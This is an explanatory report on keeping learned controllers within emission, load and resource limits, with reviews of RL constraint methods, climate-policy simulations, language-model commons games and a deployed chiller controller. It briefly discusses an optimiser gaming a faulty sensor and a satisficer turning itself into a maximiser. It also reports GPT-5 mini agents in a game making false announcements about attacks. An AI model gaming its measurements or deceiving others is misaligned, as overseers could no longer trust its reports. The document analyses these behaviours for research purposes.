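Suppose the plant's yearly emissions average exactly 3,000 tonnes, with a normally distributed variation of 100 tonnes (one standard deviation) from weather and orders. The plant satisfies a constraint on expected emissions, yet it exceeds 3,000 tonnes in about half of all years. To keep breaches to 5% of years, the average has to be 1.645 standard deviations below the limit:

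3,000 − 1.645 × 100 ≈ 2,835 tonnes

The coin-tossing plant is a more extreme case. It meets the constraint too, and it overshoots by 1,000 tonnes every other year.

Whether it is enough to limit an average depends on what the limit is for. High emissions in one year and low emissions in the next largely cancel out in the atmosphere, but a regulator that fines a plant each year will still fine it for the bad year, and a single overload can damage a cable whose average load is low. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) notes that constraints on an expected value are usually not enough for engineering systems. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, where a limit on average cost does not ensure that each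 request stays within its budget.

### How discounting shrinks later emissions

Reinforcement learning often multiplies each later reward by a discount factor, γ, slightly below one. This keeps infinite sums finite and makes training more stable. Standard formulas for constrained problems discount the constrained quantity in the same way, which is a mistake when that quantity is carbon emissions.

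With a discount factor γ of 0.999 per hour, a tonne emitted 1,000 hours (about six weeks) from now counts as 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37 tonnes, although the whole tonne enters the atmosphere. The weights of all 8,760 hours in a year add up to about 1,000, so a plant that steadily emitted 3 tonnes an hour would meet a discounted budget of 3,000 tonnes while emitting about 26,000 tonnes over the year.

The designer could shrink the budget to about 342 discounted tonnes, which is correct for a plant with steady emissions. But the controller could still free up part of that budget by postponing emissions, because a tonne emitted in late December would add almost nothing to the total calculated in January.

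Rawat's budget of 31.35 is also discounted, with γ at 0.95 per day. A factory could emit 1.57 tons every day, or about 570 tons a year, and stay within it. The discounting doesn't affect the comparison between methods, but it means 31.35 is not a yearly total. The simplest fix is to add up emissions over a fixed year without discounting, and to discount only the profit if training requires it.

### Limits on the chance and the size of a breach

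A chance constraint sets the acceptable risk directly, as P(T > 3,000) ≤ δ, where δ might be 5%. The designer has to choose carefully the period that δ covers. Bloor and colleagues write the constraint for each time step, as is common in process control. For the plant's cable, a 0.1% chance of overload each hour would allow almost nine overloads a year on average.

A chance constraint also treats all breaches alike, so a policy can satisfy it with a 1-in-20 chance of emitting 3,001 tonnes or 6,000. A tail constraint takes the size into account by limiting the average over the worst years. This average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), and for the worst 5% of years it is

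CVaR = min over ν of [ν + average of max(0, T − ν) / 0.05]

The ν that gives the minimum is the level that emissions exceed in 5% of years. The second term adds the average excess over that level in those years. With a standard deviation of 100 tonnes, keeping the CVaR at 3,000 requires average emissions of about 2,794 tonnes, 41 tonnes less than the chance constraint allows.

Both methods depend on estimates of rare events. Measuring a 5% breach rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 simulated years, and the estimate is only as accurate as the simulator. An unnoticed bias can remove much of the margin. If the plant aims for a recorded average of 2,835 tonnes and its meter reads 3% low, the true average is 2,923 tonnes, and the plant exceeds its budget in more than 20% of years instead of 5%.

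### The remaining budget as part of the state

The plant's controller already keeps a running total of its emissions. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, build a training method around the same idea. The remaining budget z starts at 3,000 and falls with each hour's emissions:

z′ = z − c

The agent's cost is the ordinary one while z is zero or more, and infinite once z is negative. Emissions only add to the total, so a controller that keeps z at zero or above every hour also meets the yearly limit. Sootla and colleagues prove that if the best policy under this rule has a finite cost, it stays within the budget with probability one. The formula above does not discount emissions, which matches how they ran all their experiments with the method.

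Software can't train on an infinite penalty, so the researchers use a large finite one, which makes the guarantee of staying within the limit approximate. In one simulated balancing task, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced breaches of the limit. Raising it to 10,000 or more brought some breaches back, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems.

In a simpler pendulum task, policies trained with Sauté RL stayed within the budget in every test run, while policies trained with a multiplier sometimes exceeded it. In the balancing task, the multiplier method met the budget on average, exceeding it from some starting positions and staying below it from others. Sauté RL did less well in a more complex navigation task, where a few runs still exceeded the limit and a few others stayed within it only by performing the task badly.

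Sootla and colleagues also trained the balancing policy without z as an input. It left much of the budget unused and performed its task less well. Policies trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 worked with budgets of both 40 and 80, and broke the limit less often than policies trained only at 60. This result supports training the plant's controller on many limits.

The huge penalty stops working as an incentive after a breach, because once z is negative the agent receives the same penalty every hour whatever it does. If a revised carbon figure put the plant over its budget in October, the controller would have no reason to cut emissions before January. A penalty that grows with the excess would give it one. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) shows that adding the accumulated cost to the state and penalising runs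 that exceed the limit is equivalent to imposing a chance or tail constraint, depending on the form of the penalty.

Severe penalties can also make learning harder. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a driver who wants the most pleasant route across a country within a toll budget. Even a reward that defines the right route exactly can be hard to learn from, because the agent may get stuck avoiding the end of the trip. A plant's controller might similarly learn early in training to leave the machines off. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded term, so its proof can bound both the lost reward and the breaches.

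Sauté RL does not prevent breaches during training, so the plant's controller would have to learn in simulation. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reports that adjusting the starting budget as training proceeds can reduce these breaches.

### Blocking actions that would break the limit

An action filter sits between the policy and the machinery. It calculates which actions are safe and restricts the policy to those. DeepMind's controller for chillers, the machines that make cold water for air conditioning, had such a filter.

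*Battery Energy Storage Sizing in PV Ramp-Rate Smoothing* (Omidi, Mishra and Almassalkhi, 2026) uses a filter for solar farms. Some grids limit how fast a farm's output may change, often to 10% of its rated power per minute, and a battery smooths the changes when clouds pass. Under that limit, a 10 MW farm that sent 8 MW to the grid a minute ago must now send between 7 and 9 MW. If a cloud cuts the panels' output to 4 MW, the battery has to supply between 3 and 5 MW. The filter narrows this range further to what the battery's power rating and remaining charge allow. With a sufficiently charged 4 MW battery, the policy can set the battery's output anywhere from 3 to 4 MW, and the farm will meet the rule.

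With a 2 MW battery, no safe action exists and the farm breaks the rule. A filter can't create one, so designers have to size the equipment for the worst case or find a way to avoid reaching such a state. In simulations with data from three real sites, the learned policy with the filter met the limit using 48% to 63% less battery capacity than a conventional controller that also met it.

For a total, the filter has to forecast. Besanson (2026), in *Green SARC*, applies one to AI agents, software that carries out tasks through a series of calls to a language model. Before each call the filter forecasts its cost in tokens, the units of text that models process, and its carbon. It allows the call only if

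forecast tokens + safety margin ≤ tokens left

and the forecast carbon also fits under a ceiling.

Besanson compared the filter with a fixed penalty in simulation. The penalty allowed a call whenever its value exceeded λ times its cost. When λ was low, the agent spent 1.7 times its budget. Even with λ tuned so that average spending matched the budget, the agent overspent in 91.5% of runs. With the filter, it never overspent and used 99.9% of the budget.

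The 91.5% figure probably overstates the usual problem. If average spending equalled the budget and runs varied evenly around it, about half of them would go over, as in the plant example. Average spending may have been slightly above the budget, or the distribution may have been lopsided. The penalty was also the weakest kind, since it did not depend on how much money was left. The experiment is good evidence against using fixed penalties for hard limits, but it provides little evidence about methods that track the remaining budget.

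The filter admits calls in the order they arrive, so early, low-value work can use up the budget. In another simulation, agents given a quarter of the tokens that unrestricted agents would use finished only 49% of their tasks. On a record of real traffic, with half the usual tokens, they finished 14%. Half-finished tasks still use tokens, just as half-finished batches at the plant still use electricity.

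Besanson first set the safety margin by assuming normally distributed forecast errors, but on real conversations a margin meant to cover 95% of calls covered only 92%. A margin taken directly from past errors came within half a percentage point of its target. Even then, a 5% risk per call allows up to 50 underestimates in 1,000 calls that are each close to the limit.

At the plant, a filter that only checks whether the next hour fits the budget would allow full production until the end of September and then shut everything down, including the heating. It should also set aside the emissions that the plant can't avoid. If heating and lighting cause 800 tonnes a year, the condition becomes

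E + next hour's emissions + 800 × (share of the year left) ≤ 3,000

At the old pace, production would then stop in early September, and the heating would stay on. That keeps the plant within its limit but is a bad production plan, so the policy still has to learn to spread the work over the year.

### Objectives that stop at a target

All of these methods still maximise something, and a strong optimiser may find a schedule that scores well only because a measurement is wrong. Some alignment researchers have therefore studied satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for aiming for a good enough result instead of the best one.

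The simplest version caps the reward. Suppose the controller receives min(tonnes saved, 1,000). In the earlier example, a schedule that disables a sensor appears to save 2,000 tonnes. The cap ties it with a schedule that actually saves 1,000 tonnes, which it would otherwise beat. This removes the extra reward for disabling the sensor, but the controller may still choose that schedule if it is more profitable. Capping the profit instead would not protect the carbon budget, because a schedule could reach the target profit and still emit 4,000 tonnes.

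In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) describes an agent with an expected target of nine paperclips, which stops once it is 90% sure it has made ten. He objects that such an agent has no reason to stay limited, because becoming a maximiser is an easy way to reach the target if it can modify itself. An agent that maximises a capped reward has a different problem, since it can always become slightly more certain by recounting its paperclips. Neither problem is a realistic concern for a factory scheduler that can't rewrite its own code.

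*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that lets the user specify a range of acceptable results for several quantities at once. For the plant, this might be a profit of at least €600,000 and emissions between 2,500 and 2,900 tonnes. The algorithm finds a policy whose expected totals fall within the range, and uses the remaining freedom to favour cautious actions. It needs a complete model of the plant, and it guarantees only averages, so the coin-tossing problem remains.

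A quantilizer is an agent that chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of a given set of actions. Suppose that the highest-scoring of 1,000 schedules is faulty. A maximiser always picks it, while a quantilizer choosing from the top 10% has a 1% chance of doing so. However, the quantilizer's schedule is usually somewhat worse than the best sound one.

Targets also have to be achievable. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) finds that one type of satisficing agent never settles on a choice if its target is too high. If a plant could not get below 3,200 tonnes and the target was lower, such an agent might keep switching schedules all year. Designers can also give a language model a bounded goal in words, but the model may not keep to it.

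### The cable and the yearly budget

The plant's 2-megawatt connection needs an action filter rather than a penalty, however large, or a limit on average load, because a later reduction can't undo an overload. The filter should leave room for meter error, and a circuit breaker should cut the power if the filter or its data fails. The filter is fairly easy to build, since each machine's load is known in advance and machines can usually be switched off.

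The 3,000-tonne budget gives the controller more room to plan. It seems best to include the remaining budget in the state, count every tonne without discounting, and add a penalty for any excess, so that each extra tonne still counts against the controller after it exceeds the budget. A multiplier can set the size of that penalty during training. The owner should also aim below 3,000 tonnes. The 2,835-tonne target assumes a fixed schedule. If the controller instead slowed down in November after a busy October, its annual total would vary less and it would need a smaller margin.

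A filter is still useful for the budget late in the year, when little time remains to correct an overrun. A multiplier alone may be enough if the owner only has to meet a ten-year average and the meter and the carbon figure have no constant bias.

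## Tests in simulation: Earth-system models and shared resources

Researchers can train the plant's controller in simulation without using up real carbon budget. They have also simulated much larger limits, with agents that set climate policy for the whole world or share the fish in a lake. Most of these tests make the problem easier because whoever calculates the reward knows exactly where the limit is.

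### An agent in a three-variable world

Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, made an early attempt to train an agent to stay within planetary boundaries. Their simpler test uses the AYS model, which reduces the world to three numbers. A is the carbon in the atmosphere above its pre-industrial level, in billions of tonnes of carbon (GtC). Y is the world's economic output in dollars a year, and S is its accumulated knowledge of how to produce renewable energy. They change as follows:

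dA/dt = E − A/50

dY/dt = (0.03 − 0.0000857 A) Y

dS/dt = R − S/50

E is carbon emissions from fossil fuels, and R is renewable energy production. Nature absorbs a fiftieth of the excess carbon each year. Without climate damage, the economy would grow by 3% a year, but damage slows growth as A rises. Knowledge grows with renewable production, and society forgets a fiftieth of it each year. As knowledge grows, renewables get cheaper and the fossil share of energy falls. That share starts at about 98%, giving initial emissions of about 10 GtC a year.

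The agent has to keep A, the carbon in the atmosphere above the pre-industrial level, below 345 GtC. It also has to keep Y, economic output, above $40 trillion a year, a floor meant to protect human wellbeing. The simulation starts with output at $70 trillion a year and atmospheric carbon at 840 GtC. The carbon figure seems to include the roughly 600 GtC present before industrialisation, so A starts at about 240 GtC. A initially rises by about 5 GtC a year, a rate that would take it past the limit in about 20 years. At each step the agent can do nothing, use taxes or subsidies to make renewables cheaper relative to fossil fuels, halve the basic growth rate, or combine the last two.

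Strnad and colleagues compared two rewards. The survival reward is 1 for each step inside both boundaries and 0 otherwise. The distance reward increases with the world's distance from the boundaries. The researchers plot success during training and give no final rate, but they report that with the distance reward, a fully trained agent always headed for a world with no excess carbon and ever-growing output. With the survival reward, some agents did the same, while others kept a fossil-fuelled economy just inside the boundaries.

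Under the model's equations, the fossil option works by holding A at about 300 GtC with an output of $41 trillion and no renewables. There the economy grows by about 0.4% a year at the basic growth rate and shrinks by about 1.1% a year at the halved one, so the agent can stay there by switching between the two rates. The survival reward gives this world the same score as the green one, although it is about 40% poorer than at the start. The agent also can no longer reach the green future and has to keep intervening forever. The distance reward avoids this outcome, but it favours unlimited output, which is harmless only because the model contains no other limits.

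The successful agents began with both measures, then dropped the growth limit before output fell below the floor. An earlier study that divided the same model's possible states into a grid had found no such path.

In a second model with seven variables, agents at first learned to do nothing between years 20 and 60. This looked safe but led them across the carbon boundary after year 100, and they needed many more training episodes to learn to act early. Discounting may partly explain this. With the study's discount factor of 0.96 and one step a year, a reward 100 years away counts for less than 2% as much as the same reward today. The agents' success later declined again, possibly because the stored experience they learned from had filled up with late years, when their choices mattered less.

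Strnad and colleagues also tested an agent that observed only population, capital and renewable knowledge, not carbon or temperature. It eventually succeeded about as often as an agent that observed every variable. However, its reward still depended on the true carbon level, so training did not include the problem of measuring carbon. Random errors in the observations did more harm, sharply reducing success in the larger model.

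### Later climate-economy agents

Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?*, returned to the AYS model with four learning algorithms and three rewards. The first was a distance reward. The second reduced the distance reward by half or more whenever the agent intervened, to represent the cost of a policy change. The third gave 1 for reaching the green future, −1 for crossing a boundary and 0 otherwise. The distance reward led to success most consistently. PPO, a widely used algorithm, scored best with it and did poorly with the other two rewards.

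The agents' success also depended on where they started. From some states they nearly always reached the green future, but from states with high output and little renewable knowledge they seemed certain to fail. The agents that succeeded acted early, even when this lowered their reward. The 2022 study *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* varied the starting carbon and output at random but kept the starting renewable knowledge fixed, because varying it made learning much harder. A policy trained this way has not been trained to handle errors in the starting value for renewable knowledge.

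Wolf and colleagues set the carbon boundary at 600 GtC rather than 345. With the parameters that Strnad and colleagues list, a fossil-fuelled economy stops growing at 350 GtC, where climate damage cancels growth. This is slightly above the 345 GtC boundary but well below the 600 GtC one. Both are looser than the planetary boundary of 350 parts per million, since an excess of 345 GtC corresponds to about 440 parts per million and 600 GtC to about 560. An agent could therefore pass even the stricter test in a world that exceeds the planetary boundary.

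Other researchers have replaced the single world government with many agents. In RICE-N, a climate-economy model that Rawat reviews, each region is a separate learner. A climate club that imposes border tariffs on outsiders remained intact in the configurations tested, and different negotiation rules led to very different climate outcomes in the same economy. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026) lets each country choose its effort on energy, methane and land use, and its investment in prevention, every year from 2016 to 2085.

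Training many agents takes a great many simulated years, so this work uses a fast approximation of a climate model. *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a neural network trained on 20,000 emission paths. It reproduces the original model's temperatures to within about 0.0004 °C and makes training more than 100 times faster. In an experiment small enough to run with either model, agents trained with the network settled on the same policies as agents trained with the original. For larger experiments, the paper recommends replaying the agents' emissions through the original model. This seems sensible, since a strong optimiser may find emission paths unlike any of the 20,000, though the check cannot reveal errors in the original model itself.

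The most detailed simulator so far is GCAM, which links energy, water, land, the climate and the economy. Zhang, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *GCAM-Gym*, let seven systems set a global carbon price every five years from 2025 to 2060. In each period, the reward includes

−0.40 × max(0, T − 1.5)² − 3C

where T is the temperature reading in °C and C is carbon-tax revenue as a share of economic output. Smaller terms penalise unequal emissions per person and jumps in electricity prices. The benchmark also records whether a policy keeps the 2060 reading at or below 2 °C, but the reward has no term for that target. It is a fixed penalty of the kind that can fail to enforce a limit. A period at 2 °C costs as much reward as carbon revenue of 3.3% of output, so the best-scoring policy need not be one that meets the target.

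C is also a weak proxy for cost. A carbon price high enough to eliminate emissions would raise no revenue, so the measured cost would be zero however much it harmed the economy. Zhang and colleagues also report defects in the temperature reading and have not established its baseline period, so a reading of 2 °C may not mean 2 °C above pre-industrial levels.

Four of the systems had 24 attempts per run. Of these, CMA-ES did best in all three of the benchmark's settings, including one with delayed feedback. CMA-ES is a conventional method that repeatedly samples price schedules and concentrates on the better ones. It beat a system that started from schedules written by a language model. A PPO agent, first trained on a simplified stand-in for GCAM, had only five attempts, and a language model that set prices step by step had three, so their results can't be ranked fairly against those of CMA-ES.

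### What the climate tests assume

In the AYS tests, the boundary is a constant in the program, and the reward comes from the true state of the simulated world. An agent that learns to stop at 344 GtC has learned to stay within a known limit. The real carbon budget is much less certain, and an agent trained to run close to a fixed limit would have no reason to leave a margin in case the estimate is revised.

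Designers could draw a different boundary for each training episode and show the agent only an estimate of it. They could also calculate the reward from delayed and biased readings, then judge the trained policy by the true state. This would show whether the agent learns to keep a margin from the boundary or to exploit errors in the readings. The results with noisy observations suggest that these changes would also make learning much harder.

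The AYS agent is also the world's only decision-maker and carries out its choices without opposition. The multi-agent models relax this assumption, but they still use fixed rules to connect emissions to temperature.

### Language models sharing a lake

Researchers can test a language model without first training it in a simulator, because they can describe the situation and the limit in words. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource for 12 months. In the fishing version, the lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, it collapses permanently.

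The largest catch that doesn't shrink the stock is half the stock, which is 50 tonnes from a full lake, or 10 tonnes per agent. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

Piatti and colleagues ran each version five times per model. Their main measure is the survival rate, the share of runs in which the resource lasts all 12 months. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version with fewer runs and added newer models.

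| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months, 2024 | Average months, 2024 | Fishing version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 | All runs lasted |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 | Not tested |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 | All runs lasted |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 | Not tested |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 15 | 1.1 | None lasted |
| Llama-3-70B | 0 of 15 | 1.0 | None lasted |
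| DeepSeek-V3 | Not tested | | All runs lasted |
| GPT-4o-mini | Not tested | | None lasted |

Models did better in the fishing version than in the other two, so the perfect scores in 2025 don't contradict the lower ones from 2024.

Agents can keep the fish in a lake alive and still catch less than the lake can sustain. In the reproduction, both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o kept the fish alive for the full year, but GPT-4-turbo caught the maximum sustainable 120 tonnes per agent and GPT-4o caught only 71.

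Curvo and colleagues found that runs usually collapsed within a month or two if the first harvest took more than 70% of the fish, while runs with first harvests below 50% lasted 12 months. The lake can recover from a 70% harvest. The remaining 30 tonnes grow to 60, and the lake would be full again after a month without fishing. Even if the agents took 70% every month, the stock would stay above 5 tonnes for five months. Most of the failing groups took far more. GPT-4o-mini's agents emptied the lake in the first month by catching 20 tonnes each. In the 2024 study, four models, including Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3-70B, did the equivalent in every run of all three versions. These groups failed before their first discussion, so their results provide little evidence about negotiation.

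Groups that mixed two models fell on either side of the 70% mark. Suppose each DeepSeek-V3 agent takes 10 tonnes in the first month and each GPT-4o-mini agent takes 20, as in a conversation that Curvo and colleagues print. A group of five with one GPT-4o-mini agent would then catch 60 tonnes that month, and those groups lasted the year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents the catch would be 70 tonnes, and one of the three runs lasted. With three it would be 80 tonnes, and every run collapsed in the first month. GPT-4o-mini agents generally agreed to take less after the first discussion, but in groups with several of them, the agreement often came too late.

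Communication helped the models that got past the first month. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions for the four best models, overuse of the resource rose by 22%. Adding a selfish newcomer to a group of GPT-4o agents cut the survival rate from 53% to 33%.

A larger effect came from one extra sentence telling each agent that if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Average survival rose by four months across the models tested. In the reproduction, GPT-4o-mini went from collapse in the first month to the maximum sustainable catch for the full year. Piatti and colleagues present the sentence as a form of moral reasoning, in which people ask what would happen if everybody acted as they do, but it also tells the agents the sustainable catch. When Piatti and colleagues asked models in isolation how much to harvest, even the best chose a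 sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from not working out the limit, rather than from a willingness to break it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing the number and the appeal to everyone's behaviour on their own.

Curvo and colleagues also reversed the task, so that agents had to remove rubbish from a shared house before it piled up. Eight of eleven models succeeded in every run, including several that had emptied the lake of fish. The researchers suggest loss aversion as an explanation, meaning the tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A simpler possible explanation is that some models tend to answer with a large number, which leads to overfishing in the lake task but to enough cleaning in the house task.

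### Harvesting and balancing for 100 steps

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) tested single agents instead of groups. They ran two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times each in four simple environments. Each run lasted 100 steps, and at every step the model received the rules, the current state, its rewards and the full record of its earlier actions.

The first environment is a potato field. If the model leaves r units after a harvest, the next stock is

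min(20, (r + 1)^1.1)

Leaving about 14.2 units is enough to refill the field to 20, so the model can take about 5.8 units a step indefinitely. If it takes everything, r is zero and only 1 unit grows back each time. According to the instructions, nothing will grow back, which is slightly wrong. Harvests must be whole numbers, and the margin for error is small. A model that starts with a full field can take 5 units every step indefinitely, but if it takes 6 every step, the field won't have enough left for the tenth harvest.

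| Environment | Good behaviour | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable resource | Let the stock grow, then harvest steadily | Haiku took too much; GPT-4o mini took too little |
| One level with a target | Top it up when it drops, otherwise wait | Both mostly succeeded |
| Two independent levels with targets | The same for each | Both sometimes drove one level far past its target |
| Two totals with diminishing returns | Divide ten units a step evenly | Both often gave everything to one total |

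In one run, GPT-4o mini let the field fill up and then repeated harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units until the end, averaging 3 units a step, about half the sustainable yield. Haiku harvested enough to reduce regrowth, but Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe its greed as moderate. BioBlue's evidence of runaway behaviour comes from the last two environments, not from its one test of a renewable resource.

The most extreme run was in the environment with two target levels. GPT-4o mini handled both reasonably at first, then added more and more to the second. By step 99 it was adding 325 units at once, and that level was almost 11,000 above its target of 100.

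### Maximising or repeating?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that such models understand the task, perform competently for a while, and then drift towards maximising a single quantity without bound. They suggest four possible causes. The model may imitate its own earlier actions, default to unbounded maximising, have difficulty keeping track of several objectives, or undergo a gradual shift in its internal state over a long, repetitive task. They don't claim to know which is right, but the printed runs help in comparing them.

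The scores are evidence against literal reward maximising. At step 99, the model earned 325 points for the units it added and lost about 110,000 for being above the target. Adding nothing would have scored better. In a run with two totals, GPT-4o mini gave all ten units to the same total for the last 95 steps. By the end this earned about 0.9 points a step, while giving them to the neglected total would have earned 7.7. It was also losing 489 points a step because of the imbalance, so even an agent that simply added up the rewards would have switched.

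Imitation fits the numbers better. In the extreme run, the additions rise in steps of five from 15 to 325, with a few interruptions. In the run with two totals, the second total's share goes 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and then stays at the maximum. In another run, the model's additions fell one at a time from 10 to 3 while the level was already more than 200 above target. A maximiser would have no reason to reduce its additions like this, and a controller would have stopped adding. But a system trained to predict the next item in a text might well continue a series in either direction.

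Imitation better explains why a series continues than why it starts. Any explanation based on imitation must also fit the results from the single-level environment, where the same models saw equally long records of their own actions and mostly succeeded. Neglect of one objective may start the drift, and imitation may then sustain it. The single-level successes also make length alone an unlikely cause, and the models' memory was far from full when the failures began. *BioBlue* doesn't measure internal states, so it can't test the fourth explanation.

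The current state contains everything these tasks require, so researchers could test for imitation fairly directly by rerunning them without the record of past actions. If the runaway series disappeared, imitation would be the likely cause, and designers could prevent much of the problem by giving a model the current readings without its own history. The researchers would also need to count the failures, since *BioBlue* reports selected examples but no overall rates.

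### A game with a false claim about regrowth

The agents in the tests described so far receive a mostly accurate account of how the resource behaves, but Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) gave theirs a false one in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*. In a game of up to 40 turns, twenty agents, all running GPT-5 mini, build industry and armies and can attack their neighbours. Industry uses up a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out. The researchers tell the agents that green energy can restore the biosphere, but it only slows the damage.

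The outcome depended largely on the size of the initial stock. At the starting level of industry, the agents use 100 units a turn, so a stock of 2,000 would last 20 turns and a stock of 10,000 would last 100. In a set of 20 runs, every game that started with 2,000 units ended in extinction, and every game that started with 10,000 lasted to the end.

In half of these runs, the agents also knew how much of the biosphere was left. With the larger stock, these informed agents were less careful, and 57% of the biosphere remained at the end, compared with 73% when agents lacked this information. The paper's abstract reports the opposite effect, but its detailed results show this decrease. With the smaller stock, the informed agents attacked each other less but still died out. Knowing the size of the stock thus did not make up for a false belief about regrowth. The study has no comparison group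 that received a true description of green energy, so it can't show how much damage the false claim did.

The agents also gave each other false information about attacks, though not about the biosphere. Each could announce its next move, and 44% of announcements didn't match what the agent then did. With explicit permission to lie, this rose to 65%. Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch as a lie, which probably overstates deception, because an agent may change its plan after seeing its neighbours' new strength. At most about 2% of announcements were promises of peace followed by an attack. The announcements still seem to have been useful, since extinction fell from 40% of runs without them to 7% with them, although fewer individual agents survived.

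### Results with newer models

Few researchers have run commons tests on recent models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a GovSim study from August 2026, used older models (GPT-4.1, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B). *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, from September 2026, used a harder version of GovSim with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two small GPT-5.4 models and Qwen 3.5. In one set of games, average efficiency ranged from 39% for Haiku 4.5 to 62% for Sonnet 4.5, and fewer than two agents survived on average. In some other conditions, no agents survived when the small GPT-5.4 models played. These figures can't show whether models have improved, because the game differs too much from the original.

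*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and capable models failed to coordinate even when they had nothing to lose by doing so.

There seem to be no published results on GovSim or *BioBlue* for the strongest models of late 2026. The original fishing game would probably be uninformative for them, since GPT-4-turbo already reached the maximum catch in the reproduction. A harder test would give the agents an overestimate of the stock, like those made for northern cod, instead of the exact figure. If five agents believed that a lake with 60 tonnes of fish held 100, they could agree to catch 50 and all keep to the agreement. That would leave 10 tonnes, which would grow to 20, and the same agreement would empty the lake the following month.

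## Results in working plants, buildings and data centres

Operators have let few learned controllers run in real plants, because a controller's mistakes can wear out machines or leave people too hot. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments. Cooling has one of the longest deployment records, probably because its energy use is easy to meter and operators already know which temperatures are safe.

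### Google's data-centre cooling

Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, and removing the heat takes more electricity. In 2016 DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, reported that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling at Google's data centres by up to 40%. The software recommended settings and human operators applied them. By 2018 a newer version controlled the cooling directly under operators' supervision, and the company reported average savings of around 30%. Both figures come from company announcements, which didn't include the data needed to check them.

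It is also unclear whether the 2018 controller used reinforcement learning. Rawat declines to count it as reinforcement learning unless a public primary source shows that it was not predictive control. A predictive controller uses a model to forecast the results of possible actions, takes the best action, and plans again at the next step. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a predictive controller that cooled a large commercial data centre. It made small, safe random changes to fan speeds and water flow to learn how they affected temperatures.

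However, DeepMind researchers later described one of their own reinforcement-learning algorithms as similar to the 2018 one. Whether the 2018 algorithm is called reinforcement learning makes little difference to staying within limits, because both algorithms forecast the results of possible settings and choose among them.

### DeepMind's chiller controller

The later work is Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. With Trane, a company that supplies building controls, they ran a learned controller on the chillers of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It works as follows:

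1. Every five minutes, it reads 50 measurements, such as temperatures, water flow and which machines are on.
2. It generates about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as each chiller's water temperature and the number of pumps running. Every combination obeys 59 fixed rules about the settings themselves.
3. For each combination, ten neural networks predict the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the most extreme value that each of 24 constrained measurements will reach.
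4. It discards any combination predicted to break a limit, after adding a margin for uncertainty.
5. From the rest, it usually picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use. In 5% of cases it tries a promising one that the networks disagree about, in order to learn more.
6. The networks retrain every day on the latest data.

For a measurement with an upper limit u, a combination survives step 4 only if

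μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose the chilled water may not exceed 45 °F (7.2 °C). If the networks predict 44.5 °F on average with a standard deviation of 0.7 °F, the controller discards the combination, because the sum is 45.2 °F.

The margin is fairly thin. If σ equalled the true forecast error and the errors were normally distributed, a combination that only just passed would break the limit about one time in six. σ also reflects only how much the ten networks disagree, so an error they all share, such as one caused by a faulty sensor in their training data, doesn't widen the margin.

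Luo and colleagues chose this action filter because they could not make either penalties or hard guarantees work for all the limits. Each penalty would have needed a weight, and they found it very hard to get weights from the people who ran the buildings. A building manager can judge whether a situation is acceptable, but has no reason to know how many kilowatt-hours one degree of excess warmth is worth. The researchers could guarantee the 59 rules on the settings, but not the other 24 limits, which apply to future measurements that also depend on the weather and on how many people are in the building. Those 24 limits hold as long as the predictions are right.

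If no combination passes the filter, or if a measurement is outside its limit by more than a set tolerance, the plant goes back to Trane's rule-based controller. A person then has to switch the learned controller back on.

### Savings, breaches and bad data

To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues let the two controllers run the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. They excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

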